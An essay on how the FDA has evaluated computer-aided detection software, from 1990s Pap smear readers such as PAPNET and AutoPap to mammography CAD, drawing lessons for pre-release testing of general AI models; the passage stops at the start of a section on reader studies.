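# What the Regulation of Computer-Aided Detection Devices Teaches About Evaluating AI Before Release

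## How computer-aided detection works and how such a device reaches the market

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks or selects the parts of a medical image or slide that may show disease. For example, a radiologist reading a mammogram may see a small triangle on the screen over a cluster of bright specks and look at that spot again. In the United States, a company may not sell such software without authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices. FDA has been making these decisions for three decades. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a review by FDA staff, gives as an early example a Pap smear reader with neural network processors that the agency approved in 1995.

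Testing before release has since become a harder problem with general AI models, such as large language models, which serve no single task. Before releasing one, a developer usually runs capability tests, which measure whether the model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. It also runs safeguard tests, which measure how well the model's refusals, filters and monitoring withstand attempts to get round them. The developer then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. CAD is a useful comparison because an outside agency, much of whose reasoning is public, had to settle many of the same practical questions: what evidence to demand, how good a result is good enough, what the maker may claim and when to relax the rules. However, a CAD test checks that a product does its one stated job well, while a capability test looks for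 things that the developer would rather the model could not do.

### From image to mark

A CAD program first prepares a digital image, such as an X-ray or a scanned slide, typically by evening out the contrast and separating the organ of interest from the background. It then searches for candidate regions, places that look even slightly like the disease. Designers tend to keep this search permissive because later steps cannot recover a tumour that the search misses. Most candidates are therefore harmless tissue.

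Next, the program gives every candidate a score. In older systems, engineers chose which features to measure, such as the size of a spot, its brightness, or the raggedness of its edge. A classifier, which is a formula fitted to images with known answers, then combined the measurements into one number. FDA guidance still describes detection software in roughly this way, as systems that combine "values, measurements, or features" taken from the patient's images. Petrick and colleagues point out that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, automates the extraction and selection of features as well as classification, so engineers no longer choose what the software measures.

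In the last step, the software applies a cut-off and marks on the screen only the regions that score above it. The clinician looks at each mark, dismisses it or acts on it, and remains responsible for the reading. With some products, the clinician reads the image unaided before switching on the marks; with others, the marks are there from the start. This order, called the reading protocol, affects how much the marks help, and the maker has to describe it on the label. FDA may treat a change to almost any part of this process as a modified algorithm, including changes to the image processing, features, classifier, training data or parameters.

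### Detection, diagnosis, triage and reading without a clinician

FDA classifies these devices by what their output is for. *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (FDA, 2020) defines computer-aided detection in the narrow sense (CADe) as software that directs the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. The definition excludes triage and recommending a diagnosis. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterises a finding, for instance by estimating how suspicious a breast lesion is for cancer. FDA has a separate category for products that do both.

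Computer-aided triage (CADt) alerts clinicians to urgent cases so they can read those images sooner. The category was modeled on ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that checks brain scans for signs of stroke. Under FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the software may not mark a location in the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and the ordinary standard of care continues in parallel for every patient. A scan should therefore still get its normal reading if the program misses a stroke. FDA also lists several risks. For example, a false alert can delay the reading of other patients' images, and a clinician can come to treat the alert as a diagnosis.

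Autonomous systems have the largest role, because their result stands without a clinician reading the image, so no human reader can catch an error. In 2018 FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first such system for eye images, which screens photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. New types of device appeared slowly, according to the chronology in *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). FDA approved the first CADe program for mammography, the ImageChecker, in June 1998. The first CADx program, QuantX, followed only in July 2017, and ContaCT in February 2018.

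Each of these types has its own rules, so the borders between them matter commercially. The types do not correspond to different technologies, since one neural network could in principle drive a CADe, a CADx and a CADt product. When FDA proposed new rules for CADe in 2018, one commenter asked how it would classify three products. FDA answered that software showing marks during a normal reading was probably CADe, software giving a numerical measure of disease risk was probably CADx, and software suggesting an order for the worklist was probably CADt.

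### How to measure accuracy

Every accuracy figure depends on a reference standard, the method used to determine the right answer for each test case. It may be a biopsy, a period of follow-up or the judgment of an expert panel. Testers compare the software's results with this standard to measure its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it does not flag.

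An invented example shows the trade-off between the two. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan, 20 of them have the disease, and a program gives each scan a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The maker can set the cut-off anywhere on that scale.

| Cut-off | Diseased people flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 980) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
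|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 49 | 60% | 95% | 19.7% | 99.1% |
| 50 | 16 | 98 | 80% | 90% | 14.0% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 19 | 294 | 95% | 70% | 6.1% | 99.9% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 20 finds seven more diseased people and raises 245 more false alarms. The maker has chosen a different mix of errors without making the software better or worse. The right mix depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which is a judgement that testing can't settle.

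The last two columns give the figures that matter most to a patient. The positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged person has the disease, and the negative predictive value is the chance that an unflagged person is healthy. Both depend on how common the disease is. If testers ran the same program at a cut-off of 50 on 100 diseased and 100 healthy people, it would flag 80 of the diseased and 10 of the healthy. Sensitivity and specificity would not change, but the positive predictive value would rise from 14% to 89%. Testers often add extra diseased cases to a test set when the disease is rare, which inflates the positive predictive value in the same way. Petrick and colleagues accept the practice under controlled conditions, since sensitivity and specificity do not change with prevalence alone, but they warn that other differences between the test cases and real patients can make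 the reported performance misleading. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide, because a program that never flagged anybody in the original example would be right 98% of the time.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, on the horizontal axis for every possible cut-off. The three rows of the table become the points (5%, 60%), (10%, 80%) and (30%, 95%). A program that scored scans at random would trace the diagonal, and a perfect one would pass through the top left corner. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect program. Joining the three points to each other and to the bottom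 left and top right corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.91. Testers can use the AUC to compare programs without first agreeing on a cut-off, but a hospital uses a program at one cut-off, where two programs with equal areas can perform quite differently.

When software marks places on an image, its score depends on whether testers check the location of each mark. If the software marks the left side of an image but the tumour is on the right, testers who score whole images count a success, while testers who score locations count both a miss and a false alarm. The rule for combined detection and diagnosis software in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, therefore requires makers to test the accuracy of any location the software gives.

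These figures mean little if the software was trained on the test cases. Petrick and colleagues describe how developers can unintentionally fail to keep training and test data separate. Images of the same patient are not independent, so they should all go in either the training set or the test set. Randomly dividing one hospital's cases into the two sets also separates them only weakly, because both sets share that hospital's scanners and practices. The researchers prefer test cases from other sites, or at least from another period.

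All the measures so far can describe the software alone, in what regulators call a standalone test. But a clinician may ignore a correct mark or believe a wrong one, so sensitivity in clinical use can differ from the software's own. A reader study therefore compares clinicians' accuracy with and without the software on the same or similar cases. According to Petrick and colleagues, FDA generally requires testing with users when a clinician must interact with a device or interpret its output.

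### Intended use

A device's intended use determines what its maker has to test. The intended use is a written statement of what the device is for, which patients it is for and who will use it. FDA uses "intended use" more narrowly, for the general purpose, and calls the disease and patient population the "indications for use," but both determine what to test. For example, a device might be intended to help radiologists find possible nodules on adults' chest X-rays. Its maker would then sample adult patients, recruit radiologists as readers and measure whether the device helps them find nodules. Results from children or emergency physicians would not show whether the device works for that use.

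The statement can also be broad, and the testing is then less thorough. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), a paper by FDA staff, explains that many scanners and image-processing products reach the market with very general indications, such as producing images of the whole body. Their makers support them with laboratory measurements and sample images, and generally supply no data on particular clinical tasks. The paper defends this practice by arguing that testing every possible task would be infeasibly burdensome. It also acknowledges that users cannot assume anyone has evaluated a given application, and that review before release "cannot anticipate all possible uses". A maker that wants a more specific indication can submit data for it. Most CAD products have specific indications, which is a large part of why FDA has been able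 to test them so concretely. General AI models have a much wider range of uses than even the products with the most general indications.

### Device classes and the routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need to give reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Class I devices need only general controls, which apply to every device and include registration, record-keeping and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, requirements written for one device type. Class III devices need premarket approval.

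A new type of device starts in class III, the strictest class, by default. This applies to any device with no equivalent on sale before May 28, 1976, when Congress amended the law, and FDA says it happens "regardless of the level of risk". The maker must then either produce the full evidence required for class III or persuade FDA that less is enough.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show |
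|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III devices | Reasonable assurance, from the device's own evidence, that it is safe and effective |
| De Novo classification | New types of low or moderate risk, with no predecessor | That general controls, or general and special controls together, give that assurance |
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II devices with a predecessor | Substantial equivalence to a device already legally sold, and compliance with any special controls |

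Under a PMA, FDA judges a product on evidence about that product, which often includes clinical trials. The ImageChecker came to market this way in 1998. The other early CADe programs for mammograms, chest images and dental X-rays also came to market through PMAs, but FDA moved this type of device down to class II in 2020.

Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 because the automatic rule would otherwise hold many products of modest risk in class III. At first a maker had to file a 510(k) application, have FDA place the device in class III, and only then ask for a lower class; a later amendment allowed makers to ask directly. Viz.ai submitted its request for ContaCT on September 29, 2017, and FDA granted it on February 13, 2018, after 137 days, compared with a statutory limit of 120. The decision also created the CADt category and made ContaCT a predicate, a device to which later makers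 can compare their own. New categories still appear by this route. In June 2026 FDA (2026) published the class II rule for image-measurement software that its maker may update under a plan agreed in advance. The first product of that type had gone through De Novo in 2023.

A category's special controls set out its evidence requirements. For CADe, FDA requires the maker to describe the algorithm and its limitations, specify the test methods and datasets beforehand, and show that the device improves readers' performance in the intended population. The test set must include enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different machines, for the maker to report performance on each with its margin of error. The label must summarise the testing and list the situations in which the device may fail. The CADt controls have much the same structure, but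 the maker must show that the device triages effectively, for instance that clinicians get to the urgent images sooner.

In the 510(k) route, the maker names a predicate and shows that the new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective, even if the technology differs. A weak predicate can therefore set a low standard. A maker of CADe software who takes this route must also meet the special controls, and so must produce evidence that the software helps its readers. A study on stored images is often enough, and a trial on patients is seldom necessary. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, calls 510(k) the easiest route and writes that it needs no new clinical trials, which is too simple for CAD because of this evidence requirement.

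Most AI-enabled medical devices now take the 510(k) route. By Mesko's count in September 2026, FDA's public list of these devices held 1,614 entries. FDA had cleared 1,553 of them through 510(k), granted 40 through De Novo and approved 21 through PMA. Radiology accounted for 1,230 entries, or 76%, but many of those devices sharpen images or take measurements and are not CAD. The list is incomplete. MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks it, notes that FDA compiles it from product codes and device summaries and sometimes adds older devices later.

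The distinction between narrow and general systems is becoming less clear in the newest devices. In September 2026 Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported a 510(k) clearance for a CADe product built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many purposes. The clearance covers only the finished product, which finds and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, not other uses of the underlying model. Generative AI, which produces text or images, differs even more from traditional devices, and Mesko found no authorised device that used it. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for advice on how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards.

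## How regulators tested automated Pap smear readers

Pap smears were an early target for automation because laboratories read so many of them by eye. A doctor scrapes cells from the cervix and spreads them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to read cells, then searches the slide under a microscope for the few cells that look cancerous or precancerous, and passes suspicious slides to a pathologist. In the mid-1990s, US laboratories read over 50 million smears a year this way. According to *Smear Campaign* (1996), a report on the first automated readers in the trade magazine In Vivo, deaths from cervical cancer had fallen by more than 70% since screening began after the Second World War.

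Reading smears was tedious and people made mistakes, but estimates of how many varied widely. The companies selling automated readers thought laboratories missed 25% or more of abnormal smears, while many professionals put the figure for well-run laboratories at 5% to 7%. AHRQ's *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, a review of the evidence for the US government, later found that the test detected only 51% of women with disease in the few studies that did not largely restrict follow-up to women with abnormal smears. The estimates differ partly because they count different things as misses. A laboratory that rereads its own slides can find only the abnormal cells that are on them. AHRQ estimated that about two-thirds of misses happen earlier, when the doctor takes a sample but no abnormal cells end up on the slide, and software that reads slides cannot correct those.

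News reports of technicians reading several hundred slides a day helped bring about a 1988 law on laboratory quality. The law required laboratories to reread at least 10% of the slides they had called negative, and laboratories usually chose those slides at random. Suppose a laboratory calls 10,000 slides negative and is wrong about 100 of them. Rereading a random 10% would cover about 10 of those errors and miss the other 90. The first two automated readers on the market were both designed to find more of the errors that random rereading missed.

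### FDA's 1994 protocol

FDA's *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* came out in July 1994, two months before the first of these two makers applied for approval. Its advice was not binding, but it works as a fairly complete protocol for testing a pattern-recognition system. FDA wanted to see the maker's whole study plan, preferably before the study began. FDA said that poor planning was the most common reason applications failed, and that once a study was done it was "almost impossible to make a poorly planned study acceptable".

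The maker had to state its hypothesis in advance and justify the number of slides. To justify that number, it had to specify the acceptable risk of finding a difference that wasn't real, the chance of detecting a real one, the sensitivity and specificity it expected, and how common the disease was. How common the disease is largely determines the size of the study. About 2 million of the 50 million smears came back abnormal each year, or 4%, so a study of 10,000 ordinary slides would contain about 400 abnormal ones, enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about four percentage points. Measuring it to within one point would take more than 150,000 slides. FDA warned that small differences between devices could have major consequences, and across 2 million abnormal smears, a one-point drop in sensitivity would mean missing 20,000 more each year.

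FDA sorted diagnoses into negative, borderline, and definite lesions of low grade or worse. The maker would first test whether the device and ordinary reading distributed slides differently among these three groups. If they did, it would compare them twice more, counting borderline slides once as negative and once as positive, and report sensitivity and specificity each way with margins of error. When a technician expressed doubt, for example by writing a question mark, the study would record the next higher grade. Setting these rules beforehand made it harder for a maker to handle doubtful slides in whatever way made its device look best.

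Other requirements dealt with who ran the test and on what:

- The maker had to test the final production model and not a prototype.
- It needed three to five sites in different places, of which only one could be its own. Each site had to supply enough confirmed cases for a separate analysis.
- Readers could not know the result of the other method or each other's diagnoses, and the code linking the results had to stay sealed until all the data were in.
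- Laboratories had to keep the original worksheets for inspection, announced or not. FDA had already turned down one application, from the slide-preparation company Cytyc, after an audit of its trial.

FDA also ranked the ways to determine each patient's true condition. The best was the clinical outcome, whether the woman developed disease, but this takes years of follow-up. The second was biopsy, which can miss the lesion and which doctors cannot reasonably perform on many women with normal smears. The third was colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with samples taken from suspicious spots. The last was having experts reread the same slide without knowing the earlier results. FDA called this a surrogate but accepted it for devices that read conventional smears.

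That concession made the trials feasible, and the main trials behind the later approvals of automated first reading relied on it. But experts looking at the same slide cannot find a cancer whose cells never reached it. When AHRQ looked for studies that had checked negative results by colposcopy or biopsy, it found one for PAPNET, the first of the automated readers, and none for its competitor AutoPap.

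Two other provisions later mattered for AutoPap. FDA said it would treat studies on stored slides as feasibility studies only. It also said that makers of "black box" devices, which leave people little or no opportunity to intervene, might have to show that the software performed reasonably across the full range of specimens it would be used on. For conditions too rare to appear in a trial of any practical size, FDA suggested that makers state on the label that performance was unknown and plan a study after release.

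Most of this could also apply to general AI models. A developer could fix its hypotheses in advance, test the version it will release, and have most of the testing done elsewhere. The ranking of endpoints is harder to apply. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon cannot wait to see whether someone builds one, so the evaluator will nearly always have to rely on a surrogate measure.

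### Two devices for a second look

In 1995, FDA approved PAPNET, a neural-network reader made by Neuromedical Systems. A laboratory first read a smear in the ordinary way. If the result was negative, it could send the slide to a company centre, where a scanner picked out the 128 cells or clusters most likely to be abnormal and recorded their images on a digital tape. The slide and the tape came back within two to four working days. A specially trained technician looked at all 128 images on a screen. If they all looked normal, the smear stayed negative. Otherwise, the technician re-examined the slide under the microscope and referred it to a pathologist if it still looked suspicious.

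NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC, which operated in the laboratory, gave each negative slide a score for how likely it was to be abnormal. It scanned the slide at low power to map it and then at high power to examine it, which took six to eight minutes. The laboratory chose to reread the highest-scoring 10%, 15% or 20% of slides. Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, call the selected slides an "enriched" population. A person then judged what was on those slides, without AutoPap displaying any cells.

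The FDA's outside advisers, the Hematology and Pathology Devices Panel, considered the two devices on successive days in August 1995 and recommended both. The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* reported that in a test of 1,247 smears, PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones, or 97%.

That figure is a sensitivity, so it leaves out any false alarms among the other 713 smears. Also, 43% of the slides in the test were abnormal, compared with about 4% in ordinary practice. More importantly, PAPNET was meant for smears that a person had already read as negative. The abnormal slides in that group may have been missed because they hold only a few abnormal cells or because inflammation hides them, and the test was not limited to such slides. The figure also depends on both the software's choice of 128 images and the technician's reading of them.

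A study at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, which Chang and Blank reviewed for a cancer information website, used PAPNET on 5,478 smears that had already passed as normal. The system classified 71% of them as negative without further review, which left roughly 1,600 slides for someone to re-examine under a microscope.

Neuromedical tested PAPNET on misread smears. It reviewed earlier smears from 228 women with cervical cancer and found that laboratories had misdiagnosed those of 72 women. A company scientist said PAPNET could have led to a diagnosis at least a year earlier for 92% of the 72. This is the more relevant test because the missed smears came from women with cancer, but for the same reason it cannot measure false alarms. The company's application also included a much larger trial of 12,052 samples from 10,003 patients at ten laboratories, according to *Neuromedical Systems,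 Inc*, a notice in the Gray Sheet, a device-industry newsletter.

NeoPath compared AutoPap with the legally required rereading of a random 10% of slides. It claimed that AutoPap was up to five times better at finding missed abnormal slides, and eight times better for precancers and cancers confirmed by biopsy. In the earlier example, a fivefold gain would mean finding about 50 of the 100 errors instead of 10. AHRQ's review estimated that AutoPap selects 70% to 80% of missed slides when a laboratory rereads 10% to 15% of its slides. Laboratories would correct a smaller share, because the technician still has to spot the abnormality on the second reading.

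FDA approved both devices that autumn, for narrow uses. FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) limits that device to slides a person has already classified as normal. In March 1996, the agency enforcing the 1988 law confirmed that laboratories could use it in place of random selection. FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) describes PAPNET as an addition to all the rereading that laboratories already had to do, so it could not replace any of it.

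Buyers could not compare the two companies' results, even though both companies had the same guidance document. One company had measured its device against random rereading and the other mostly against manual screening, and they used different kinds of slides. A director at a large national laboratory told In Vivo that people "can't make rational decisions about these products". FDA had asked whether each device was safe and effective for its own stated use, which doesn't require a common test set. Buyers of AI models face the same difficulty when each developer reports its own tests.

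### From second look to first reading

Neither company could expect to make large profits from second looks, which add to a laboratory's costs. NeoPath had originally wanted to automate the whole reading but had settled for quality control because, according to In Vivo, FDA's policies kept changing. In June 1996, NeoPath asked FDA to let AutoPap do the first reading. Clinica's *Neopath files initial screening premarket approval application (PMA) for AutoPap* described the request as covering all the Pap slides a laboratory processes.

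The panel met on September 27, 1996 and recommended against approval. According to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* column, it called for additional prospective studies comparing AutoPap's review with ordinary review by cytologists. In a prospective study, the laboratory enrols slides as they arrive, before anyone knows the diagnoses. The panel's request was consistent with the 1994 document, which had given little weight to studies on stored slides.

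FDA had approved AutoPap a year earlier for quality control, to find slides that people had misread, but the device needed a new trial before it could read slides itself. The same error has different consequences in the two roles. If AutoPap gives an abnormal slide a low score in quality control, a person has already read that slide once, and under random selection it would probably not have had a second reading anyway. In a first reading, a low score may mean that no person reads the slide at all. The mix of slides also differs, because a technician has already taken out most of the abnormal ones before quality control, whereas a first reader gets all of them, along with the badly prepared slides. Technicians may also work differently if they know how the machine has ranked a slide.

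*The AutoPap System for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) reports the trial that NeoPath then ran. Each slide went through two complete procedures. In the first, the laboratory followed its usual practice: a technician read every slide, and a random 10% got a second reading. In the second, AutoPap ranked the slides, and the lowest-ranked quarter or so was archived as normal without a technician reading it. Technicians read the rest knowing each slide's rank, and about 15%, taken from the highest ranks, got a second reading. When the two procedures disagreed about a slide, a further review determined the right answer.

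The AutoPap procedure found significantly more of the abnormal slides, both when borderline slides counted as abnormal and when only definite lesions did. It also had better specificity and was equivalent at recognising unsatisfactory slides. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* reports a 33% gain in detection, including two possible cancers that technicians had missed.

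The trial compared the two ways of running a laboratory that FDA had to choose between. However, a laboratory can find more abnormal slides overall and still make a new kind of error. For example, if 400 of 10,000 slides are abnormal, ordinary practice might find 300. AutoPap might archive 2,500 slides, including 10 abnormal ones, and the technicians, with fewer slides to read and a ranking to guide them, might find 340 of the remaining 390. The laboratory would then find 40 more abnormal slides, but no person would have looked at 10 of the 60 it missed, and a technician might have caught some of those easily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many such slides there are and how serious they are, which the overall comparison does not show.

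The study was also limited because it reviewed only the slides on which the two procedures disagreed. If both called a slide normal, the study counted it as normal, so lesions that both missed made both look more sensitive than they were. The comparison between the procedures is more reliable than either sensitivity figure alone.

Accounts of the trial also differ on its size. Another of The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* notices says that NeoPath submitted prospective data from about 31,500 slides in August 1997. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* gives more than 25,000, from five laboratories. Neither explains the difference. Most likely, the larger number counts every slide submitted, and the smaller one counts those left for the main comparison after the study dropped slides that the machine could not process or that were otherwise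 unusable. If so, the study excluded up to a fifth of the slides. That matters because the slides a machine rejects are unlikely to be a random sample.

As of December 1997, CDC's *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides* still described both automated readers on the market as limited to second looks. On January 28, 1998, the panel voted 8 to 0 that the new data were adequate and recommended approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. FDA approved the device for primary screening on May 5, 1998, 23 months after NeoPath applied.

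FDA approved AutoPap for limited autonomy. According to beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of FDA's record, the device may identify up to 25% of the slides it successfully processes as needing no further review, and must pick at least 15% for a second manual review. The approval excludes slides that the laboratory has designated as high risk, such as those from women with an earlier abnormal result, an HIV infection or bleeding after menopause. A person therefore still reads the smears in which a missed abnormality is most likely to be cancer.

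NeoPath chose the 25% rate itself. Its chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory managers, that the company had asked for a lower rate than it thought AutoPap could handle because it could demonstrate superiority at 25%. A higher rate would have saved laboratories more work, but it would also have required archiving slides with higher scores.

FDA's record classifies this whole episode as a labelling change to the 1995 device, but changing the indications for use involved a rejection and a trial on tens of thousands of slides, and took almost two years. NeoPath needed evidence for the device's role as well as for its software, and it needed more evidence for a new kind of slide. When laboratories began using slides on which a machine had spread the cells in a thin layer, NeoPath ran another clinical trial with AutoCyte, which made one such machine.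 The Seattle Times' *Neopath Being Sold To Autocyte* (1999) mentions this trial. FDA then approved AutoPap for those slides separately, according to the record on PubAnnotation, and kept the 25% limit.

Such a change of role is much easier with a general AI model. If a company has a model suggest changes to its software for an engineer to check, it can change a setting and let the same model make the changes without review. The AutoPap record suggests treating this as a new use and testing it again, with the people and the workflow included. Good results from the supervised role would not be enough, because they partly reflect the engineer's corrections.

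### When a person sees only part of the slide

FDA approved Cytyc's ThinPrep Imaging System in June 2003. For every slide, the software picks 22 small areas, called fields of view, and an automated microscope shows each one to a technician. If the technician sees nothing abnormal, the reading ends. Otherwise the technician has to examine the whole slide, which has about 120 fields. Nobody therefore looks at roughly four-fifths of a slide that passes. The system would look less autonomous than AutoPap if judged by how many slides a person handles, but in both systems the software determines what goes unexamined.

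FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*, describes a study of 10,742 patients at four sites. The same technician read each slide twice, first in the ordinary way and then, at least 48 days later, with the imaging system. Differences in skill between technicians therefore could not explain the result, and the gap and a change in slide order made the slides harder to remember. The main analysis covered 9,550 patients. The largest group of exclusions was 732 slides that the machine could not read, most often because of air bubbles. A laboratory would have to read such slides by hand.

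Cytyc also dealt with part of the problem of shared misses. Three independent pathologists reviewed every slide on which the two readings disagreed and every slide that both called abnormal. They also reviewed a random 5% of the 8,550 slides that both had called negative. Cytyc's *ThinPrep Imaging System* label reports that 3 of those 428 slides were in fact borderline. Scaled up, that implies around 60 shared misses in the whole study. Without the sample, both methods would have looked seven to eight percentage points more sensitive than they do here:

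| What counts as abnormal | Abnormal slides | Sensitivity, ordinary reading | Sensitivity, imaging system | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline or worse | 692 | 75.6% | 82.0% | +6.4 (2.6 to 10.0) |
| Low-grade lesion or worse | 375 | 79.7% | 79.2% | −0.5 (−5.0 to 4.0) |
| High-grade lesion or worse | 139 | 74.1% | 79.9% | +5.8 (−1.1 to 12.6) |

Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant, and it came mostly from two of the four sites. The difference ranged from a loss of 2.8 points at one site to a gain of 14.4 at another, where ordinary reading had been weakest. A system can look better simply because the people it is compared with perform worse. FDA requires separate results from each site, which makes it possible to see this.

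Even a study of this size contained only one confirmed cancer. Cytyc therefore ran a separate test on 33 slides from women with biopsy-confirmed cancer, some with as few as 5 to 20 cancer cells. In every case, the 22 fields included abnormal cells that would have led the technician to examine the whole slide. General AI evaluation has a similar problem with rare, serious failures, and a small test of only such cases is a sensible supplement to a large, realistic one. But 33 successes out of 33 are still compatible with a true miss rate of around 9%.

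After the main study, Cytyc changed the system's hardware and software, so the 9,550 results no longer described exactly the product it planned to sell. It ran a second study with the same basic design but only 537 usable cases, adding known abnormal slides so that there would be enough to measure. The imaging system again did at least as well as ordinary reading, and FDA approved the modified version without convening its panel. Developers of general AI models change their products far more often than Cytyc did and could not repeat a full evaluation each time. Asking them for a smaller repeat, weighted towards the cases that matter most, is more realistic.

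## How regulators tested radiology aids together with their readers

The Pap smear trials compared whole laboratory procedures, including the people, because the machines took over part of the reading. A radiology aid only adds marks to an image that the radiologist still reads in full, and a mark helps the patient only if the radiologist notices it, believes it and acts on it. FDA therefore had to work out how to test software whose benefit depends on how the radiologist responds to it.

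### The 1996 workshop

On January 26, 1996, FDA held a public workshop in Rockville, Maryland, as a first step towards guidance on computer-aided diagnosis, a term that then also covered detection software. According to its summary (FDA 1996), the agency wanted advice on which features of a device should determine how closely to regulate it, and on how to measure performance.

Robert Schmidt of the University of Chicago, where radiologists had been trying out a detection program for over a year, reported that such software found about 85% of breast cancers on mammograms, with one or two false marks per image. Radiologists missed an estimated 30% of cancers, about twice the share the software missed. A screening examination usually has four images, and only about five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, so among 1,000 women the program would mark about four of the five cancers and 4,000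 to 8,000 harmless spots. A radiologist who followed up every mark would recall nearly every woman for more tests, and one who got tired of the marks might dismiss the ones on the four cancers.

Speakers disagreed about how much this should affect the testing. Stanley Lapidus of Tufts University argued that FDA should approve any device that could, by itself, tell diseased from healthy cases better than a human, but he also wanted results from people reading the same material without the device. David Zahniser of Cytyc pointed out that taking part in a trial makes people more attentive, so a trial needs an unaided group that is just as alert as the aided one. Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories worried that in everyday use people would instead become complacent because they had a machine to back them up. Suppose a radiologist who normally finds 80 of 100 cancers relaxes and finds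 75. The software must then find five of the missed cancers just to bring the total back to 80, and a standalone test cannot detect the drop in the radiologist's performance.

Many participants favoured ROC curves for measuring performance. If a device's marks only make a radiologist more willing to recall women, the radiologist will find more cancers but also raise more false alarms, and so will move to another point on the same curve. The area under the curve (AUC) rises only if the radiologist gets better at distinguishing women with cancer from women without it.

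Participants also warned that makers often mixed their training and test cases. One suggestion was to give outside experts the algorithm and representative data so they could check a maker's results, but companies worried about their trade secrets.

### ImageChecker and the earlier films

R2 Technology applied for approval of the ImageChecker in December 1997, and FDA granted it on June 26, 1998. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the device is approved for use only after the radiologist's initial reading. If radiologists follow this order and read as carefully as before, the device's marks can only add findings.

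In its announcement, FDA (1998) credited the device with raising radiologists' detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88, and cited company studies covering more than 40,000 mammograms. The company did not have radiologists read 40,000 mammograms with and without the device's marks. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) described the work in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*.

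The researchers collected earlier mammograms, which radiologists had passed as normal, from 427 women whose cancer was later found at screening. Looking back, they could see the cancer on 286 of these. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 of the 286 should have led to a recall. The software marked the cancer in 89 of those 115, or 77%.

These films make good test cases because they show cancers as they look when radiologists miss them. The test resembles the PAPNET test on misread smears. But no radiologist in this part of the work used the marks to make a decision. FDA appears to have calculated its figure of 88. The agency estimated that for every 80 cancers radiologists detect, they miss 20, overlooking about half of those and misjudging the rest as benign. If the software marks 77% of the ten overlooked cancers and the radiologist acts on every one of these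 marks, the total rises from 80 to 87.7.

A separate study used most of the 40,000 mammograms to measure how often 14 radiologists recalled women before and after their clinics installed the device. The recall rate was 8.3% before and 7.6% after, so the false marks had not led to many more unnecessary recalls. But radiologists who ignored the marks completely would have produced the same result. The company had shown that the software marked missed cancers and that radiologists did not overreact to it, but not that radiologists could pick the few correct marks out of the many false ones.

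FDA's advisers had few doubts. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reports that FDA medical officer William Sacks told them the device could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists were identifying. The claim that FDA allowed in 2002, which beudamed's *IMAGECHECKER M1000* reproduces, also describes a potential benefit, saying that the device could lead to earlier detection of "up to" 23.4% of the cancers found at screening in women who had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before. A sample of about 430 women would give the stated margin of error, 19.4% to 27.4%, so the claim most likely rests on the same 427 earlier films.

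By 2008 the device belonged to Hologic, which left clinics to measure how their own radiologists responded to it. Its manual, *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), warns that individual practice patterns may influence the results and advises each radiologist to monitor them. Buyers could also choose among three cut-offs, which gave 1.0 to 2.0 false marks per case and found 83% to 90% of masses.

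### A reader study step by step

The usual way to measure how detection software affects clinicians' performance is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several clinicians each read the same images with and without the software.

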